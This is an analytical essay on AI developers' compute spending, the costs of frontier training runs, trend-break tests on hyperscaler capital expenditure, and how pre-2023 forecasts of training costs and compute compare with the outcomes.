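OpenAI's and Anthropic's total spending on compute is better known than the cost of any single training run, because both companies have given accounts to investors. The table shows these totals in billions of dollars.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | – | 0.43 |
| 2024 | 6.8 | about 2.8 |
| 2025 | 16 | about 6.8 |
| 2026 | 50 planned | 18.8 in nine months |

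OpenAI's compute bill for 2024 is the only one with a detailed breakdown. Journalists saw documents that listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, "amortized over 'multiple years'". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. It added this to the training figure, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two, and got $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the research cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

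The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. They also leave out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Still, the figures are consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported heavy losses.

OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, provide a second source for 2025. They show costs of $34 billion, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, which would be a little under $17 billion. This isn't a direct check on the $16 billion, because OpenAI also rented computing from other companies and may have paid Microsoft for other things, but the two figures are similar.

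Anthropic's compute spending has grown faster than OpenAI's, which has grown about threefold a year. Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The rise was especially steep in 2026. Anthropic's compute bill was around $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, and Sacra, which researches private companies, gives $9.863 billion for the third. Part of this increase came from higher prices, so Anthropic's computing power probably grew less than its bill. The company blamed a fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute that cost more than usual.

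Inference for a growing number of customers also raises these bills, even if a developer trains exactly the same models as before.

### How much of the bill is the final run

Cotra assumed that a whole project to train a transformative model would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final run. Denain and Wu compared that assumption with actual spending by OpenAI and by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

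| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share used in final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with models that came out about a quarter later, since companies pay for training some months before they release a model.

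MiniMax's share is the least certain. A large part of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on video.

All three multiples exclude inference. Including it raises OpenAI's 2024 total to $6.8 billion, or 14 times the cost of its final runs. The multiple without inference is fairer to compare with Cotra's assumption, since she was describing the cost of developing a model, not of selling it.

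On that basis Cotra's range looks reasonable, with OpenAI at its top edge. But the two quantities differ in ways that pull in opposite directions:

- Cotra's project also pays for salaries and data. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in total, of which $6.8 billion was for compute, according to Epoch AI. Costs of that kind could therefore raise the multiple by up to two fifths.
- OpenAI's $5 billion covered every project in the company, including the video model Sora and the experiments for later models. Cotra's factor is for one project. The largest run alone, for GPT-4.5, cost about a thirteenth of the $5 billion, but much of the other spending had nothing to do with GPT-4.5.
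- Denain and Wu count only the final runs of released models. If a company completes a large run and keeps the model to itself, the cost ends up under research, although Cotra would have counted it as a training run.

For these reasons, I would not put much weight on the exact multiple, but the order of magnitude seems reliable. The three companies differ greatly in size and sell different products, yet each spent less than a quarter of the money on final runs.

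The multiple can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute in the final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Reinforcement learning had begun to improve models more cheaply than larger pre-training runs did. Scaling up reinforcement learning to the size of GPT-4.5's training would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI probably didn't want to wait while its competitors released new models.

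AI may push the multiple higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that ideas and experiments are each of limited use without the other. If AI systems help researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, a developer has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Research compute could then grow much faster than the compute used for final runs. This prediction comes from a simple economic model, but it fits what OpenAI did in 2025.

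### Anthropic's disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations in training, including some that had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

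Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same points publicly. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and not just more compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that he also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $180 million at 2026 rental prices and 40% utilisation. Anthropic spent more than 50 times that on compute in the third quarter. Ten such runs would have cost $1.8 billion, about a tenth of its compute bill for the first nine months of the year. Low utilisation during reinforcement learning could make each run a few times more expensive, but the final runs of most Claude models would still be a small part of that bill.

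The word "most" allows for exceptions, which matter here because Cotra and the XPT forecasters were asking about the single most expensive run. In a comment on backslashN's post, the forum user Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did use more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost about $420 million at $2 an hour, somewhat more than GPT-4.5. That would be a sixteenth of Anthropic's whole compute bill for 2025, including inference. If half of that bill was for research, research compute would have cost 8 times as much as the run, which is well inside Cotra's range. However, both the FLOP figure and the research share are guesses.

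Nesov, one of the outsiders whose estimates were too high, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, on about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the hardware estimate and concluded that the models were probably smaller too. Nesov now guesses that the very large run Anthropic has put off until January 2027 will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. On H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, that would cost $1.6 billion at New Carlisle's amortised price and $2.7 billion at the 2026 rental price.

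It is less clear how far to lower estimates for other companies. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so competitors' runs may be larger for models of similar ability. The estimate for GPT-4.5 shouldn't change much, since it is based on the cluster's size and the run's length. Estimates inferred from a model's price or performance are more doubtful, because a developer with better algorithms can reach the same performance with far fewer operations.

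### What counts as one run

When Cotra wrote her report, a model usually came from one long computation, perhaps followed by a small amount of further training. By 2026 a released model usually came from several long computations, sometimes months apart.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The model has to produce many attempts before it can learn from them, and producing them is inference, the same kind of work as answering a user. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses only 5% to 20% of a chip's top speed. At 10%, 10^26 operations on H100s at $2 an hour cost $560 million, four times as much as at 40%.

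A developer can also repeat the later stages of training. OpenAI built its first reasoning models, the o-series, by training existing models further. Epoch AI presumes these were GPT-4o and its smaller version, and estimated that the further training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the original training. When the original and the retrained model are both on the market, Denain and Wu count the original training only once. That is sensible for adding up a company's spending, but it makes the later model look very cheap.

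Pretraining can also continue after a release, and Nesov thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic now do this. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, releases it, and then releases three improved versions, each after another 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training. The last version has had 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP of training in total, an eighth of it since the previous version. At $2 per H100-hour, its training cost $225 million if one counts all of it, or $28 million if one counts only that last eighth.

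Developers also train small models to imitate the answers of large ones. The small model's training run may cost little even though it depends on the large model's expensive run. Denain and Wu count generating artificial data as research, so the cost of producing those answers wouldn't be included in the cost of the small model's final run.

The most useful figure to compare with the forecasts made before 2023 is probably the cost of all the training that went into one model's final state, including pretraining and reinforcement learning but not experiments or the training of other models. Cotra was forecasting the total that goes into a single model, and splitting the work into stages doesn't change that total. A strict reading of "one continuous computation" would give a lower cost for the same model. If reinforcement learning took half of Grok 4's training operations and ran at 10% utilisation,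 the whole training cost $1.3 billion, but the pretraining alone cost about $270 million.

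## Whether spending growth changed or an old trend went on

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta roughly quadrupled their yearly capex between 2015 and 2020, from $23.8 billion to $94.2 billion, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Fast growth therefore began before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Spending behaviour changed only if spending after the release departed from its earlier trend.

### Three kinds of change

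Suppose a company raises its budget by 30% a year. If it spends twice the trend amount one year and then returns to 30% growth, the level of spending has jumped, and it stays at twice the old trend. If the company instead starts raising its budget by 70% a year, the growth rate has changed, and spending is 1.3 times the old trend after one year and 3.8 times after five. These two changes are hard to tell apart early on, because the faster growth takes about two and a half years to bring spending to twice the old trend.

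The reasons for spending and the sources of money can also change, for example from research budgets to expected revenue and outside capital. The spending figures may not show this change. A company could start paying with loans instead of profits and still raise its budget by 30% a year, and its spending curve would look the same for as long as it could borrow.

### How a breakpoint test works

Steady percentage growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. To test for a change in growth at some date T:

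1. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of spending.
2. Fit another line that may bend at T, with one slope before and another after.
3. Compare how far the data lie from each line.

(To test for a jump in level, let the line break at T instead of bending.)

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because it has an extra number to adjust. Its better fit therefore suggests a change in growth only if random scatter around a single trend would rarely produce as large an improvement.

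The usual calculation of that probability assumes that the analyst chose T before looking at the data, but people often choose T because the graph seems to bend there. Random scatter makes almost any series seem to bend somewhere, so the best of many dates will seem to mark a real change even if nothing changed. To correct for this, the analyst can create thousands of artificial series with no break, search each for its best date, and count how often the improvement is as large as in the real data. In a long series, the improvement has to be roughly twice as large to count as significant as it would for a date chosen in advance. A cruder and more cautious correction is to multiply the probability by the number of dates tried.

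Epoch AI ran tests of this kind on training compute in 2024 and found that a single steady trend described notable language models better than a trend with a sudden break. The best-fitting date for a break was November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, with an implausible fitted growth rate of 71-fold a year afterward. But the break didn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters, and when Epoch AI repeated the search on random resamples of the data, the best-fitting date ranged from January 2018 to November 2023.

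### Six years of capex

Vanguard's series has one figure for each year from 2020 to 2025. The table shows each year's capex in billions of dollars, its logarithm, and the values from the two fitted lines.

| Year | Capex | Log₁₀ | Straight line | Line that bends in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 97 | 1.987 | 93 | 105 |
| 2021 | 131 | 2.117 | 120 | 122 |
| 2022 | 159 | 2.201 | 156 | 142 |
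| 2023 | 154 | 2.188 | 202 | 165 |
| 2024 | 241 | 2.382 | 262 | 257 |
| 2025 | 416 | 2.619 | 339 | 403 |

The straight line grows 30% a year, while the bent line grows 16% a year until 2023 and 56% a year afterwards. The sum of squared errors, measured in logarithms, is 0.0248 for the straight line and 0.0065 for the bent one, about three quarters less.

That sounds decisive, but the bent line uses three adjustable numbers to fit six points, which leaves only three points' worth of information for judging the scatter:

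> F = (0.0248 − 0.0065) ÷ (0.0065 ÷ 3) ≈ 8.5

If spending followed a single trend, scatter alone would produce a ratio this high about 6% of the time. That narrowly misses the conventional 5% threshold, even for an analyst who had chosen 2023 in advance as the date of the bend. An analyst could also have placed the bend in 2021, 2022 or 2024, and multiplying by the four possible dates raises the probability to about 25%.

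Adding Vanguard's consensus figure for 2026, $777 billion, as a seventh point strengthens the case for a break. It lowers the probability to about 1%, or 5% after the correction for choosing the date. But it also moves the best date for the break from 2023 to 2024, and 2026 isn't over. Epoch AI considered only breaks with at least ten points on each side, a rule that would exclude every date in this series.

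Quarterly data offer limited evidence on whether spending growth changed. Epoch AI's figure of about 70% a year since GPT-4 (72%, with a 90% range of 66% to 78%) comes from eleven quarters starting in the second quarter of 2023. These data measure recent growth quite precisely, but the series has only five earlier quarters and doesn't give an earlier growth rate for comparison. Epoch AI also chose GPT-4's release as the starting date, so the figure is not evidence that growth changed then.

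### Whether the starting point was low

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Vanguard's figures grow 64% a year from 2023 to 2025, but only 38% starting from 2022 and 34% starting from 2020. The 34% rate is almost the same as the 32% a year that Voronoi's figures imply for 2015 to 2020.

Extending Voronoi's trend gives $163 billion for 2022, $215 billion for 2023 and $373 billion for 2025. Actual capex, including Oracle's, was $159 billion in 2022 and $154 billion in 2023. For 2025, subtracting Oracle's $35 billion from Vanguard's total leaves $381 billion for the same four companies. Capex was close to the old trend in 2022, more than a quarter below it in 2023, and close to it again in 2025.

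The low year for capex was 2023, although people who attribute the surge to a low base usually cite 2022, when technology shares fell after the pandemic boom. A low base can explain the growth up to 2025, because the four companies would have spent about as much that year if they had kept growing at their 2015 to 2020 pace. It can't explain the plans for 2026, when that pace would have brought spending to $491 billion and the companies planned up to $740 billion.

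The old trend is based on only two data points, though, and capex in 2020 may have been unusually high because Amazon was building warehouses to meet pandemic demand. If so, the underlying trend was slower than 32%, and capex rose above it before 2026.

### A total can bend when its AI part doesn't

Capex at seven large American and Chinese cloud companies was lower in the second quarter of 2023 than a year earlier, while their spending on AI infrastructure accelerated, according to New Street Research analysts cited in Fierce Network's *Hyperscalers are spending big on AI*. The flat total for 2023 therefore included AI spending that was growing fast.

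This can produce a bend in the total without any change in the growth of AI spending. Suppose ordinary capex stays at $130 billion a year, while AI capex starts at $15 billion in 2022 and grows 2.6 times a year:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| AI | 15 | 39 | 101 | 264 | 685 |
| Total | 145 | 169 | 231 | 394 | 815 |
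| Vanguard's figure | 159 | 154 | 241 | 416 | 777 |

The total stays within about 10% of Vanguard's figure every year. The total's growth rises from 17% in 2023 to more than 100% in 2026, although AI capex grows at a constant rate. AI makes up two thirds of the total in 2025, which agrees with the rough estimates of its actual share.

Three adjustable numbers can fit five points fairly easily, so this doesn't show that AI capex grew so smoothly. The example also contains a break of its own, because ordinary capex had been growing fast until 2022 and in the example it then stops growing. But the example does make the 70% figure a poor guide to how AI spending changed, so one has to look at AI capex directly.

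### New computing capacity jumped

Chip sales are the most direct measure available, and they changed abruptly. The total computing power of chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates start in 2022. Adding up Nvidia's main AI chips, including the versions for China, gives these totals in H100-equivalents:

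| Quarter | Computing power sold |
| --- | --- |
| Q2 2022 | 71,000 |
| Q3 2022 | 74,000 |
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 |
| Q1 2023 | 92,000 |
| Q2 2023 | 212,000 |
| Q3 2023 | 343,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 |

The total computing power of the chips Nvidia sold was nearly flat during 2022 and then more than doubled in a single quarter. In the last quarter of 2023, it was 5.8 times as high as a year earlier. Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful because the H100 had replaced the older A100. Customers spent 4.6 times as much, based on Epoch AI's assumed prices.

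This looks more like a one-time jump than a lasting increase in the growth rate. If capacity was also growing 2.5 times a year before 2023, the sixfold rise would amount to ordinary growth combined with a one-time jump of about 2.4 times. Nvidia's data-centre revenue followed a similar pattern. On Epoch AI's figures, it grew 3.2-fold from $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion the next year, then 2.4-fold to $115.3 billion the year after. But the chip series has no data from before 2022, and a few flat quarters are too few to estimate the old growth rate reliably, so growth since 2024 could be faster than the old rate, slower or the same.

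### The cost of the largest run kept roughly to its trend

The cost of training runs has the longest record of the AI quantities. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by compute when it came out. It counted the cost of each run as electricity plus the value the hardware lost during training. On this measure, costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as high but almost the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year.

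Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million and calculated that, on this trend, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The trend can be checked against later models:

- **GPT-4.5, February 2025.** The trend gives $220 million. The estimate of $390 million for this model uses rental prices, so the comparable figure is perhaps $195 million.
- **Grok 4, July 2025.** The trend gives about $310 million, while the amortised estimate is $530 million and possibly over $1 billion. Part of the gap arises because the $530 million includes buildings, which Cottier and colleagues left out.

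GPT-4.5 was close to the trend and Grok 4 was above it. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or 2.0 times a year. Epoch AI's current figure for growth in training costs is 3.5 times a year. The estimates of recent growth therefore fall on both sides of the old trend of 2.4 times a year.

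With so few runs and such uncertain costs, a moderate acceleration could easily go unnoticed. If growth had risen to 3.5 times a year after GPT-4, the largest run of July 2025 would have cost about $740 million, well within the uncertainty about Grok 4's cost. An acceleration as large as the one in capex would be easier to see. Capex growth rose from 32% to about 70% a year, which roughly doubles the slope on a logarithmic scale. The same doubling for run costs would have raised their growth to 5.8 times a year, and the largest run would have cost $2.4 billion by July 2025, at least twice what Grok 4 plausibly cost.

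Training compute shows no acceleration either. Epoch AI's 2024 tests found strong evidence of one change in growth among the largest models, a slowdown around 2018 to 4.2 times a year. A forecaster who started from GPT-3 in 2020 and assumed fourfold yearly growth would have predicted 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, half the estimate for GPT-4. The tests used data up to May 2024, so they provide little evidence about the years of heaviest spending.

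| Quantity | Yearly growth before 2023 | In 2023 | After 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscaler capex | 1.32× (2015–20), 1.28× (2020–22) | 0.97× | 1.64× to 2025 |
| Computing power of new chips | nearly flat during 2022, earlier growth unknown | about 6× | 2.5× |
| Compute of the largest language-model runs | about 5× since 2020 | no clear change | about 5× |
| Cost of the largest run | 2.4× since 2016 | no clear change | 2.0× to 3.5× |

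Total capex clearly sped up more than the cost of a single training run did, but the evidence doesn't fully support the stronger claim that capex broke from its trend while run costs stayed on theirs. Chip purchases jumped in 2023, but total capex moved clearly above its older trend only with the plans for 2026. Developers could buy far more computing without a matching change in their largest runs because most of the computing went to experiments and to serving users.

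### What drives the spending

The five hyperscalers' capex has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021 (Poleg, *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue*), so company growth alone doesn't explain the recent rise. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares capex with revenue at large American companies over ten years and describes a "regime shift beginning in 2023" at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The paper bases this on a chart of yearly averages, not a breakpoint test. Apple had no comparable increase, and companies that merely use AI don't spend noticeably more on capex than others. Spending behaviour therefore changed at a handful of companies, the ones that own the data centres.

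These companies are spending in anticipation of revenue, and they had some reason to expect it. According to Epoch AI, the combined revenue of the leading AI developers grew more than ninefold in 2023 and 2024. This differs from the reason Cotra had in mind for spending the first few hundred million dollars, because a research budget isn't tied to sales in this way.

The companies at first used their own money. S&P Global (2026) calculates that companies in the S&P 500 index held cash worth 3.3 times their yearly capex in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom, and have since been drawing down that cash, partly to pay for data centres. The Decoder reports that Alphabet began to borrow heavily only in 2025, and that Amazon and Nvidia have since sold bonds. Outside capital became important for the hyperscalers about two years after chip sales jumped, so it can't have started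 the surge, though it may determine how long the surge lasts.

### A large wave or a lasting change

Investment in technology has often come in waves. BOND, an investment firm, describes two decades of companies building first for storage, then for distribution and now for computation. In the typical cycle S&P Global describes, companies keep investing even as interest rates rise, then cut back when new projects no longer earn more than their financing costs. On this reading, companies were absorbing the investment of the pandemic boom in 2023, and the years since have been the next upswing.

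A breakpoint test can't distinguish a temporary upswing from a lasting change until it is clear whether a downswing follows. Analysts' forecasts suggest how the surge could prove cyclical. In Vanguard's consensus forecast, capex reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If the pre-2020 trend of 32% annual growth had continued, capex would reach $1.1 trillion in 2029 and nearly $1.5 trillion in 2030. If the analysts are right, capex will be back on its old path by the end of the decade, and the surge will have brought spending forward by a few years.

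Analysts' estimates have been too low so far, and FactSet notes that they have repeatedly raised them and postponed the expected peak in growth. Even if spending does level off at $1.1 trillion a year, it will be far higher as a share of the economy than it was before ChatGPT. By early 2026, investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks had doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of American GDP, according to Epoch AI.

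### ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Nvidia's orders

Dinsdale of Synergy Research dates the surge from the release of ChatGPT, while Epoch AI starts its capex trend with the release of GPT-4. In the chip data, the sharpest change comes between April and June 2023, two quarters after ChatGPT and just after GPT-4. Customers order chips months before they receive them, so some of the chips delivered that quarter were probably ordered before GPT-4. The two releases were less than four months apart, and quarterly sales can't separate their effects.

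Nvidia's new chip, the H100, is a more serious alternative explanation. It went on sale in the third quarter of 2022, before either release, and Nvidia was increasing production just as demand rose. A better chip would have raised the computing power sold even on unchanged budgets. But customers spent 4.6 times as much, and the H100 was only about one and a half times better per dollar than the A100 at Epoch AI's assumed prices. That improvement alone is unlikely to have persuaded them to spend so much more. Production still affected the timing, since Nvidia could deliver only as many H100s as its suppliers could make.

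Total capex rose later than chip sales. Microsoft raised its spending in 2023, but the other large companies mostly waited until 2024, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A decision made in early 2023 could therefore affect chip purchases within months but construction spending only in 2024 and 2025. This is why the yearly data don't give a clear date for the break.

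## Whether the outcomes lay inside the published ranges

The most expensive training runs of 2024 and 2025 cost several times more than the XPT superforecasters thought likely, but probably less than Cotra's best guess. The 2022 compute forecasts were also too low. The size of each error depends on which year's dollars one uses and which costs and runs one counts.

### Putting the costs on one basis

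Cotra's figures are in 2020 dollars, and Hadshar compares the XPT forecasts directly with them. American consumer prices rose about 21% from 2020 to 2024 and about 24% from 2020 to 2025, so GPT-4.5's estimated cost of $390 million is about $320 million in 2020 dollars.

That estimate uses rental prices, as Cotra's original report did. An amortised estimate would be roughly half as high, based on the ratio Cottier and colleagues found.

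Both forecasts cover unreleased models, so GPT-4.5, which probably finished training in September 2024, counts towards 2024 even though OpenAI released it in February 2025.

The table uses rental costs in 2020 dollars and includes every completed training run with a published estimate. The investment and capital expenditure figures are in current dollars.

| Forecast | For | Central value | Range | Outcome | Verdict |
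| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, cost | end of 2021 | $80 million | – | GPT-4 cost $40–80 million in 2022 | About a year early, unless a larger run stayed secret |
| XPT superforecasters, cost | end of 2024 | $35 million | $10–70 million (90%) | about $320 million | Far above the range |
| XPT experts, cost | end of 2024 | $60 million | – | about $320 million | 5 times too low |
| Cotra, cost | 2025 | $1 billion | $300 million in the conservative scenario | about $560 million, possibly over $1 billion | Within a factor of about 2 |
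| Epoch AI's projection, FLOP | 2025 | 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 | about 5 × 10^26 | Above the range |
| Metaculus Pros, FLOP | 2023 | 6.5 × 10^24 | – | at least 2 × 10^25 | At least 3 times too low |
| Metaculus Pros, FLOP | 2025 | 2.9 × 10^25 | – | about 5 × 10^26 | 17 times too low |
| Metaculus public forecast, FLOP | 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | – | about 5 × 10^26 | 8 times too low |
| Metaculus Pros, investment in AI companies | 2025 | $340 billion | – | about $580 billion | 40% too low |
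| Metaculus public forecast, investment in AI companies | 2025 | $489 billion | – | about $580 billion | 16% too low |
| Hyperscaler capex | 2025 | no forecast | – | $416 billion for four companies | Nothing to score |

### How badly the XPT range failed

GPT-4.5 cost about nine times the superforecasters' median forecast, while the top of their range was twice the median. One miss doesn't show that a forecaster's 90% ranges are too narrow, but the size of the miss is stronger evidence. If the superforecasters' uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they gave a run that expensive less than one chance in a million. This probability shouldn't be taken literally, because the range is built from group medians, but a slightly wider range would still not have included GPT-4.5's cost.

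Other ways of counting give different results:

| What one counts | Most expensive run by the end of 2024 | Compared with $10–70 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All runs, rental cost | $320 million ($165–620 million) | Above |
| All runs, amortised cost | $160 million ($80–310 million) | Above |
| GPT-4 as the most expensive released model, rental cost | $40–80 million | Near or just above the top |
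| GPT-4 as the most expensive released model, amortised cost | about $35 million | Inside, at the median |

The last row leaves out unreleased models, which the question included, so the superforecasters may not have been as exactly right as it makes them look. GPT-4 may also not have been the most expensive released model, because Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, probably used more than twice as much compute. The first year to resolve in Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years* came out at $178 million, above the XPT range even in 2020 dollars.

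The conclusion for all runs is hard to overturn. Even on an amortised basis, GPT-4.5's cost would fall to about $55 million only if the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price were all at their lowest plausible values.

The error is also large when measured in years. At the growth rate implied by the superforecasters' medians, the largest training run would not cost $320 million until about 2051. If the cost started at the top of their range and grew at their highest rate, it would reach that level around 2039.

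*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* points out that it was unclear in October 2022 how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4, which left the forecasters without an important piece of information. Epoch AI later estimated about $50 million, so the largest training run had probably already cost more than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 when they submitted their final answers.

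Discussion within the tournament may have made the experts' forecast worse. The experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters and then lowered them. The superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount.

### Why Cotra's scenarios can't be scored for coverage

Grok 4, the largest training run of 2025 with a published estimate, would have cost about $560 million in 2020 dollars at rental prices, or $430 million on an amortised basis. If half its operations were inefficient reinforcement learning, the rental cost would rise to about $1 billion.

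Most of these estimates lie between Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million and her best guess of $1 billion, but this doesn't count as a hit because she attached no probabilities to her scenarios. Suppose the true cost was $430 million and her uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If she thought there was a 10% chance of a figure below $300 million, the outcome would be at her 18th percentile. If she thought the chance was 30%, it would be at her 36th. Neither result would be surprising, though the first forecast would have a narrower range of uncertainty.

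An outcome falling inside a range would also mean little without a stated probability, because anyone can make a scenario range wide enough to include the outcome. Percentiles discourage this because if a forecaster's 90% ranges always contain the outcome over many questions, the ranges are too wide.

Cotra's best guess was too high by a factor of about 1.8 at rental cost, or 2.3 at amortised cost. The XPT superforecasters' best guess was too low by a factor of 9 at rental cost, or 4.6 at amortised cost. Cotra was closer on both measures, despite forecasting two years earlier and for a later date.

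One combination of assumptions reverses this order. If "2025" means the beginning of the year, the run to compare is GPT-4.5, and on an amortised basis Cotra's figure was about six times too high, a larger error than the superforecasters' factor of 4.6. This is a rather harsh reading of the forecast, but the report's wording allows it.

### An accurate compute forecast with two errors in it

Cotra's original figures implied a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. This was by far the best forecast of compute in the table's period, but it was partly luck, because two errors nearly cancelled out. She overestimated the cost of the run by a factor of about 1.8 and underestimated FLOP per dollar by a factor of about 2.2.

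Her 2022 revision removed that balance, because it implied a training run of 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times too high. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, renting H100s bought about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, almost exactly the superforecasters' median for 2024.

However, the superforecasters were answering a question about the retail price of chips, and Hadshar judged in 2023 that the answer was already above their 90% range. An H100 that ran at top speed for four years would perform 1.25 × 10^23 operations. At a price of $30,000, that would be about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, six times as many as a developer got by renting. This calculation leaves out electricity, buildings, networks and the cloud company's profit, and assumes the chip never waits for data. The superforecasters were therefore wrong about chip prices but close to the amount of computation developers got per dollar.

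The 2022 compute forecasts don't have this problem, because comparing them with the outcomes doesn't require choosing a price. They were too low by more than the uncertainty in the outcomes. The upper end of Epoch AI's projection for 2025 was 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over half the estimate for GPT-4.5 and less than a third of the estimate for Grok 4. The largest run of 2025 had already reached the bottom of Epoch AI's range for 2030. Such estimates should be treated with caution, since Anthropic has disclosed that outsiders overestimated its training compute, but the estimate for Grok 4 would have to be eight times too high for the Metaculus public forecast to be right.

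Forecasters in another Metaculus tournament overestimated compute, but their overestimates provide little evidence about forecasts of training runs. The compute questions that *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* covers were about measures such as chip performance per dollar and the capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Scientists mostly use those supercomputers for simulations, and some of the fastest lack the kind of chip that AI developers use.

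### Investment and capex

The investment forecasts were much closer than the compute forecasts. Stanford's AI Index puts corporate investment in AI at about $580 billion in 2025, including acquisitions, compared with the Metaculus Pros' forecast of $340 billion. The forecasters were almost certainly predicting this broader total, because the series behind the question stood at $176 billion in 2021, while private investment alone was only about $92 billion the following year. Private investment reached about $345 billion in 2025, almost exactly the figure they had forecast for the broader total.

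On that basis, the Pros' forecast was 40% too low and the public forecast was 16% too low, although the two groups' compute forecasts for the same year were wrong by factors of 17 and 8.

None of the forecasts of spending on training runs covered capital expenditure, so the data-centre boom does not show that Cotra was right or that the superforecasters were wrong.

The early papers on how long the compute trend could last are also hard to score, because almost any slowdown in growth would have been consistent with the limits they described. Lohn and Musser did make a testable prediction when they doubted that anyone would soon spend $13 billion on a single model, and so far they have been right.

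### What the tournament's organisers scored

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of the year. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives results for four AI questions but not for the cost of the largest training run. It also mentions "other AI progress indicators", which may include spending. The tournament's rules let an expert panel decide the answer if there was no authoritative source, so an official result would have required someone to choose among outside estimates.

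The published results show the same bias towards slow progress. On the four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. For training costs, that rule would have predicted that the $10 million some teams took as the current cost would stay the same through 2024, an even larger error than the superforecasters'.

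### Hadshar's judgement in 2023

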